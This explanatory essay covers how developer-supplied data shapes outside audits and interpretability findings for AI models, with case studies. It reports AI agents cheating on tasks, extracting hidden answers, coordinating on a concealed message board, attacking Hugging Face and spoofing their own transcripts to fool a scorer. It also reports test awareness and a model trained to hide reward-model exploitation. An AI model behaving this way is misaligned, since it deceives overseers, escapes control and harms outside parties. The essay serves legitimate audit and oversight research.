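# Auditing AI systems when the developer controls the data used to probe the model

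## What an outside audit of an AI model relies on

In an outside audit of an AI model, people from outside the company that built the model examine it, and often the company as well. Most of the models audited are large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents. Developers usually keep the most capable ones on their own servers, so an outside auditor needs the developer's permission for any test that goes beyond ordinary use. The auditor often also needs the developer's data, such as example inputs, prompts, transcripts of earlier tests, and scores from other models for comparison. Whoever picks this material influences the result, even when the model runs normally and nobody has tampered with anything.

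*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation operating it, such as testing how often the model lies to its users. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement that its model lies in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the claims or know that the company meets some standard. It usually includes both evaluation and verification.

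An auditor who verifies a developer's test result tends to rely on the developer's own material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes replication testing, in which an outside auditor reruns the developer's test. The Forum notes that this may require full documentation of the original, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics. Small changes in wording can change a result, as can settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. An auditor may therefore be right to reuse the developer's prompts. But a successful replication shows only that those prompts produce the same result again. Other prompts might give a different result, and checking this requires independent methods, which the Forum treats as a separate kind of work called robustness assessment.

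### How far into the model an auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. Brundage and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full visibility into weights, architecture and training data, and place a gray-box level between black-box and white-box access.

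In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho divide access into levels, starting with the model's output, then the raw scores behind it, then the hidden layers, one at a time from the output inward. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. The number of queries and network size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. For recognising lies by large language models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

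Access to a model doesn't guarantee control over the data used to probe it. An auditor can have all of the model's weights and still test it only on prompts that the developer wrote.

White-box work is nevertheless becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to catch trouble by reading what a model writes. However, findings about a model's internals depend on chosen data at more points than findings about its outputs do, because most of the tools for studying internals need example data before they can produce anything.

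### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one version of the Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model represents, or why it acts as it does, that rests on internals such as activations.

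Lincroft and colleagues distinguish methods that only read activations, which show what information is present, from methods that change an activation and measure the effect on the output, which show what information the model uses. This distinction matters when reading an audit because an activation can contain information that has no effect on the answer.

A detector is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to recognise one thing, such as deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build theirs from contrasting prompts. They instruct a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one run, and a deceptive person in another. In both runs they insert the same opening of a reply, "The blue whale is the...", and discard the activations from the last few words, where the statement would turn out true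 or false. Since the reply is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations has to come from the instruction. A logistic regression, a standard method for telling two classes apart, then assigns a weight to each number in the activation, and the weighted sum gives a score for any new text. The detector flags text that scores above a threshold someone has set. Only the two instructions define deception in this procedure, so a different pair produces a different detector, even if it has the same name.

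Much of the literature calls such a classifier a "probe". This confuses discussions of audits, because people also speak of probing a model with inputs. Natarajan and colleagues use "probe" for the classifier, while Goyal and colleagues use it for the network that stands in for the auditor. Probe data are the inputs that someone runs through the model to study it. A developer may supply the classifier, the probe data or both, so an auditor who hears that "the probe came from the company" should ask which.

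A sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts that people can name. Single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything on their own. A widely used hypothesis, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a model has more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. The autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation, with a penalty for using many units at once. It learns a large set of directions, or features, and needs only a few of them to rebuild any one activation. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the name's reliability depends on the range of inputs they examined. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian text and in images.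 When the researchers amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying activations from one prompt's run into another's. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. First, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. Then it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one part of the activations with the saved values from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part carried enough information to determine which city the model names.

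The direction of the swap changes what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting the original activations into the altered prompt shows which of them are sufficient for a behaviour, while putting altered activations into the original prompt shows which are necessary. Either way, the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences above are about where a landmark is, so comparing them doesn't show what makes the model answer with a place at all. A researcher who wanted to find that would need a different comparison prompt.

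The newest tools turn activations into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-language questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took another route. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version comes close. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

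FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many examples. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their reconstructions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, the model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model's own. The rhyme changed to match in about half of the attempts.

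The score rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't check whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found invented details in the descriptions, though these usually fitted the theme of the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims. They also found that longer training can make such a tool worse at some auditing tasks.

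### The inputs behind every finding

All of these tools need material from somebody, and so does a plain black-box test. The blue-whale detector can serve as the example.

| Input | What it covers | In the blue-whale detector |
|---|---|---|
| Probe data | The inputs that someone runs through the model to study its behaviour or internals | The conversations that the finished detector scores |
| Prompts and test setup | Instructions, settings, and the examples from which a tool learns | The honest and deceptive instructions, the opening of the reply, the choice of layer |
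| Baselines and thresholds | The standard of comparison, and the score that counts as a flag | A simpler detector to beat, and the score at which a conversation counts as deceptive |
| Records | Transcripts, logs and labels from earlier work | The labels that mark each test conversation as honest or deceptive |

Brundage and colleagues list what a company may give an auditor access to. One entry includes test datasets, prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs, along with the results of earlier evaluations. An auditor may well receive the data together with the developer's conclusion from it.

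An audit's results can vary widely with the probe data alone, as an example from Anthropic shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, describes using a tool that translates activations into text to measure how often Claude internally registers a situation as a test but gives no hint of this in its writing. The tool's descriptions showed signs of such awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

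All three figures, which Anthropic published side by side, may be right. They measure different things, and only the data determines what each one measures. Suppose a developer gave an auditor a thousand transcripts without saying where they came from. If half came from the benchmark and half from real conversations, the auditor would find awareness in about 13% of them. If a tenth came from the benchmark, the figure would be about 3%, with the same model and tool. An outsider could run a public benchmark without the company's data, but only the company has the real conversations, so nobody outside can reproduce the figure needed to interpret the other two.

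### Three ways a supplied dataset can mislead

Sometimes a developer with no intent to mislead hands over whatever data was easiest to get, or data that suited an earlier purpose, and it has a flaw that affects the result. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw when it re-examined eight lie detectors from earlier work. In several of the training sets, deceptive replies came with one instruction and honest replies with another, so the instruction revealed the label. Examples are easy to collect this way, and doing so need not have involved any bad intent. The researchers then built cases in which telling the truth and following the instruction were separate. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets might give the right sum in the wrong brackets or a wrong sum in the right ones. Many of the detectors tracked something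 other than truth, such as compliance with the instruction, and all eight failed at least one of three tests of this general kind.

Favourable selection is harder to see, because every item in the set is genuine and only the set as a whole favours the developer's preferred result. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists "selective use of supportive data" among the common flaws in safety reasoning. A company with forty test runs might give the auditor only the twelve that went well. It may do so without meaning to deceive, if the team sincerely thinks the other twenty-eight runs were faulty and has a reason for each. The auditor has to learn how many runs there were, because studying the twelve closely won't reveal the omission. Brundage and colleagues call a broader version of this difficulty the completeness problem, the task of confirming that a company has left out nothing material.

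Data has been altered if someone has edited a transcript, changed a label or replaced one output with another. Goyal and colleagues simulated a case in which a developer receives the auditor's query and reports the model's response to a different input. They used 1,500 small classifiers as the models under audit and had an auditing network judge whether each response was real. Access to the classifiers' activations was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most, presumably because activations near the input still contain information about it. The activations don't help if the developer supplies them and has altered them too. A company can also alter data innocently, for example by removing something relevant when it strips personal details from transcripts before sharing them.

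An auditor can often establish what happened to a dataset, for example that unfavourable runs are missing or that a transcript differs from the log, without learning why. The finding should then describe only the data. A dataset in which the auditor finds nothing wrong does not prove good faith. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet achievable.

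## Listing every input to the audit and who supplied it

An auditor has to know who handled a dataset before deciding whether it was carelessly assembled, favourably selected or altered. The simplest way to find out is to make a table before testing starts, with a row for each input. In each row, the auditor writes down who chose the input, who could have changed it before the auditor saw it, and whether the auditor can replace it.

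These answers often differ for a single input. Suppose a developer runs a public benchmark on its own model and sends the auditor the score. Academics chose the questions, but the developer chose the settings and could have changed the score. The auditor can replace the score by running the benchmark again. If the developer instead sends a selection of its customers' conversations, it controls every aspect of that input.

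Naming someone under "who could have changed it" records that they had the opportunity and doesn't accuse them of anything. Most developers could have edited almost everything they supply. If the auditor doesn't know who could have changed an input, the entry should be "unknown".

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows why the list should separate choice from control. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. African evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili,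 but no document shows them running a model. The paper also splits design in two, because the people who contribute tasks often aren't the people who decide what counts as harm or how to score an answer. The scoring rule should therefore have its own row.

An earlier template, *Audit Cards* (2025), covers the auditor's identity, the audit's scope and method, access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the audit. These headings describe an audit as a whole, so when its inputs come from very different sources, readers can't tell from the headings which conclusions depend on the developer.

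### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 using its own tasks and a good deal of material from OpenAI.

| Input | Who chose it | Who could have changed it | Could METR replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | METR | METR | Already its own |
| Rule for scoring attempts that cheat | METR | METR | Yes, and it reported three versions |
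| The final model, and a "railfree" version | OpenAI | OpenAI, which ran both on its servers | No |
| The model's raw reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool for tests | OpenAI | OpenAI | Partly, since METR has its own agent software |
| Answers to a risk questionnaire | METR wrote the questionnaire, OpenAI the answers | OpenAI | No |
| Scores on other benchmarks | OpenAI | OpenAI | Only by rerunning the benchmarks |
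| Reports of incidents inside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| The published text | METR | OpenAI, which had to approve it | Only where it rested on public information |

The first two rows suggest that this test was very independent, but METR didn't consider any of the resulting estimates robust. METR's tasks measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them.

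METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the benchmark scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, and the trend is evidence that doesn't come from OpenAI. But someone who noticed only that METR had used its own tasks would overestimate how independent the conclusion was. An auditor can prevent this by marking the rows that each conclusion depends on, which may not be the rows that took the most work.

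The same applies to what METR wrote about the model's motives. Sol had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR reasoned that if the company can catch these, it would probably also catch something worse. Part of the evidence is a set of incidents that OpenAI found through its own monitoring and shared. METR could not count the incidents that the monitoring missed. It acknowledges that, without deep access to internal systems, nobody can check whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitoring.

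The last row of the table covers the text of METR's post, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. Both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and it did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

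### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two months later, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on a much deeper investigation inside the same company. The report concerns an incident that began on OpenAI's servers in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified vulnerability. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked.

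Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last one.

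| Input | Who chose it | Who could have changed it | Could the investigators replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven questions | METR, Redwood and OpenAI | The same three, by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Period, 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| First 285 or so transcripts | OpenAI, by searching for signs of the intrusion | OpenAI and the agents | No, but they could ask for more |
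| 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set | OpenAI, with a search similar to one METR had proposed | OpenAI and the agents | No, but they could test how complete the set was |
| 1.2 million entries from the message board | The agents' own naming habit picked them out | OpenAI and the agents | No |
| The main model in the attack | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, OpenAI had deactivated it |
| The AI model that read the transcripts | OpenAI supplied it free of charge | OpenAI | Only if OpenAI let another model read them |
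| The published text | METR and Redwood | OpenAI, which could redact non-public information | No |

The period covered by the investigation limited what the investigators could find. OpenAI said the period started on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the repository then, but confirming this was outside the agreed scope. The end date has better support, since Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with that. But OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators didn't look at either of these, and they also didn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

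The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model in the attack, an unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident so that its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators had only records of its past behaviour. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, whose copies made up the other 5% or so.

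#### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

On the first visit, which was meant to be the only one, the investigators received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got roughly 200 others. OpenAI found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a reasonable way to find attackers quickly during an investigation, but the resulting set can't show what share of the agents on the message board joined the attack, because the search was more likely to find those that did.

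The investigators suspected that much of the activity was missing from the set of transcripts. On their second visit, they tested this by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, and the estimate settled at roughly 30% of the activity covered.

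METR had already sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing transcripts and describe their gaps, because collecting more would take substantial time. After the tracing results, it collected a larger set and invited the investigators back a third time. It selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set. They estimate that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. The difference comes from transcripts that end early or lost material when an agent's software environment reset.

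Nothing in this sequence suggests that OpenAI was hiding transcripts. METR describes the company as forthcoming, and OpenAI helped show how incomplete the first set was. Still, a report written after the planned two days would have been based on about a third of the relevant activity, and the investigators would not have known what fraction they had seen. Some findings in the published report, which METR identifies in footnotes, still come from that first set. They include the scans for whether agents knew the attack was out of bounds, which covered between 10 and 30 transcripts.

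#### Who read the transcripts, and who falsified them

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve scans over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, and checked a small part of the results by hand. The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code submission with a deliberately innocent label but did not say explicitly that this was deceptive.

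The developer's own model interpreted most of the evidence, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. A second model from another company might have caught some of the errors, although it would have had blind spots of its own.

The agents under investigation had also falsified some of the records. They wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task as intended, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain clear evidence of such spoofing. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments,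 but subtler spoofing would be designed to be harder to find. The investigators didn't learn of the successful spoofing until their third visit, and an earlier scan for deception had missed it.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise, but this attestation doesn't cover any changes the agents made. OpenAI copied the message-board records on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent. When the audited system can act on its own records, the list of inputs should include it among those who could have changed them.

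Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish thirty of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by the conclusions.

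### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers publish many results about their models' internals in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports how often the model seemed to recognise, without saying so, that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken awareness. The card gives a total of 7.6% of the model's turns in its test conversations, which leaves about 0.3% for turns that showed both.

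In an input table for this result, "Anthropic" would fill the first two columns from top to bottom. The rows are still worth writing out, because they show how many decisions went into the figure:

- **Conversations.** Anthropic's scenarios supplied the situations, and two of its models played the investigator. One of these was Mythos Preview itself.
- **Filter.** An AI judge removed transcripts in which the scenario or the instructions mentioned testing or monitoring.
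- **Reading.** Anthropic applied its activation verbalizer, the part of a natural language autoencoder that turns activations into text, at one position, the colon before each of the model's replies.
- **Grading.** Anthropic then graded these descriptions for signs of awareness. It set aside another 9.4% of turns as ambiguous.
- **Comparison.** The same method found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

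Anthropic also built a detector from contrasting prompts, some describing a situation as a test and others describing the same situation without this framing. The percentages, including the 6.5% that Apollo Research cites, come from the verbalizer and not the detector, though Apollo mentions both tools when it cites the figure. Anthropic found the detector somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, and used it mainly to pick out examples that both methods flagged. The weak correlation is a reason for caution about either tool, since two good measures of the same thing should agree more often.

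The unit of counting matters at least as much. The 6.5% is a share of single turns. About 29% of conversations showed some unspoken awareness (71.3% showed none). So did a majority of the complete investigation transcripts, each of which can contain several conversations. Anthropic notes that some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses the test more openly, which may explain part of this. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures from the same transcripts.

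The method has since changed. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that 43% of test transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge gives a high score only if the awareness seems connected to something the model chose to do. The corresponding figures for three other recent Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%, so the 43% can reasonably be compared with those, but not with the 6.5%, which has a different unit and criterion. Cheema also criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete results.

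An outsider can write new scenarios for a released model but can't read its activations, so they can't repeat any of these measurements. Apollo Research, which tests models for several developers, wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's internal evaluators. That would let auditors rerun the verbalizer on their own conversations.

### Who paid for the test, and who had seen it

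The three columns can miss a developer's involvement in a test that comes from a third party. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. By then, OpenAI had announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would check results independently using a set OpenAI had not seen.

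The input table would list Epoch AI as the party that chose the problems, and a reader might assume that this input was independent. But a developer can benefit from a test just by seeing the answers in advance, even if it doesn't change the test. Whether or not OpenAI trained on the answers, an outsider who didn't know about the arrangement couldn't have considered the possibility. For a benchmark, the row should therefore also record who paid for it and who had seen it before the test. Some of this information is now easier to find. Epoch AI's *support us* page lists funders and clients, including Google DeepMind for a 2026 evaluation of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

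*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

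The 68% depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and on what developers choose to cite in a system card. It also describes who ran each evaluation, not who supplied the inputs. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was external, yet most of the inputs in its table trace back to OpenAI. So probably more than 68% of evaluations depend on developers' material in some important way, but nobody seems to have measured the share.

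Outside evaluators will often have to leave "no" in the last column. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most have had no access to developers' live internal systems, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month trial inside OpenAI. The first two columns can be just as hard to fill. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, and their interviews indicate that companies give these disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or meet a legal requirement.

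## How the choice of example inputs changes what interpretability tools report

When an auditor can't replace one of the developer's inputs, it helps to know how much replacing it would change the finding. Researchers have measured this for several interpretability tools by keeping the model fixed and changing only the data. Each tool uses the data at a different point, so different checks are useful for each.

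### Concept explanations

A concept explanation explains a model's answer using things people recognise, for example that the model called a photo a bedroom because it contains a bed. To produce one, a researcher runs the model on images in which people have already marked the objects, then looks for objects that correlate with the model's answer or with some part of its activations. These images usually come from a different dataset than the one used to train the model.

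Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this dataset matters. They used three methods to explain one classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ran each method twice, once on 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once on 10,103 images from the Pascal dataset.

The first method predicts the classifier's answer from a weighted list of objects. For "hockey arena", the objects with the most weight were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the images came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. The Pascal list for "cornfield" included tire and dog.

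The second method labels individual neurons. The two datasets led to very different labels for 60 of the 123 neurons. For example, one neuron was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. Other pairs of labels were close, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

The third method finds a direction in the activations for each concept, much as a deception detector does. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers compared the directions from the two datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.08, even though the directions could be used to detect their concepts reasonably well in both datasets.

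The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the make-up of the datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a method that looks for correlations has far more chances to find one involving dogs in Pascal. A concept that nobody labelled can't appear in the explanation.

An object can also appear in an explanation without being a step in the model's decision. A fourth method explained "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise each of these, all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it is doubtful that the model first detects the toilet and then infers the room.

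The researchers tested each method on only one model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. They recommend using a dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is hard for an outside auditor, who often doesn't know what the training data looked like. The developer does know, so its dataset may well be the best available, but the auditor has little to check it against.

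The auditor can at least ask why the developer chose the dataset, which concepts its labels cover and how often each concept appears. To test the explanation, the auditor would generate a new one from a second labelled dataset that contains the same concepts in different proportions, and rely only on the concepts that appear in both explanations.

### Labels for neurons and features

The name of a neuron or feature comes from the inputs that activate it most, so the name can only describe something in the collection that was searched.

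Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly the choice of example inputs can mislead researchers. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron they studied, they picked the ten sentences from a given source that activated it most.

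On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those asking what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had only the Quora data would probably have called it the song-title neuron, and the top examples would have supported that label.

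Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in BERT's activations, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful, and the annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for those directions. The researchers attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. Each source also occupies its own region, so the resemblance will differ from source to source.

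A label with ten convincing examples is weak evidence. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders still produced features with plausible labels when trained on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

Some meanings do carry over between data sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single source, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. About 6% of pairs had the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets, compared with the 3% or so expected if the trends in the two sources were unrelated.

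Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by searching more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make one particular next word more likely. The researchers used the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text, and the prompts that activated each neuron most came from at least two parts of the Pile. They think such neurons are less prone to the illusion, but they looked only at the strongest activations and don't rule it out.

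Language models now often write the labels. The model usually proposes a description from examples that activate the feature, and a test then checks whether that description predicts where the feature activates in held-out text. This catches labels that are simply wrong, but it misses labels that are too narrow if the held-out text comes from the same source as the examples. For instance, a "song title" label for neuron 221 might have passed a test on other Quora questions.

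The auditor needs to know which texts the developer searched to produce each label that a finding depends on. Replicating a label takes fairly little effort. The auditor picks two or more unlike collections of text, including one that resembles the situation the finding is about, and has someone who doesn't know the original label name the unit again. Inputs that activate the unit only moderately are also worth including. The developer can support this without handing over the model, by running the auditor's text and returning the unit's activation on each token.

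### Sparse autoencoders

The choice of text affects a sparse autoencoder's features before anyone names them. The autoencoder learns these features from the text, and it may not learn one for something that is rare there.

In 2024, researchers tested this on the "refusal direction" of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it makes the model more willing to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the model with identical settings, each on 400 million tokens, one using text from the Pile and the other using conversations with chatbots.

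More than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did. One of the three Pile features that contributed most responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers attribute this to harmful requests being rare in the Pile, which makes an autoencoder with about 33,000 features unlikely to learn one for them. The Pile autoencoder was only moderately worse on the usual quality scores. On chat data, it explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat autoencoder. The experiment used one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, so chance may account for part of the difference.

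A similar gap appeared in a more realistic exercise, in which AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper listing the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in earlier work, auditing agents succeeded when they had an autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents, and failed when it did not. The researchers' own autoencoder, trained only on general text, had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

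If a developer says that its autoencoder contains no feature for concealment, this may be true but reveal little about the model. The autoencoder's training data may have included too few examples of concealment for it to learn such a feature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues used autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models to test whether features that track if a question is answerable in one kind of dataset also do so in others. The results were inconsistent, so a feature can match its label on the developer's examples but no longer match it on the auditor's.

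#### Whether the same features come back

Even on the same text, two training runs of a sparse autoencoder produce partly different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. One autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of its features across seeds.

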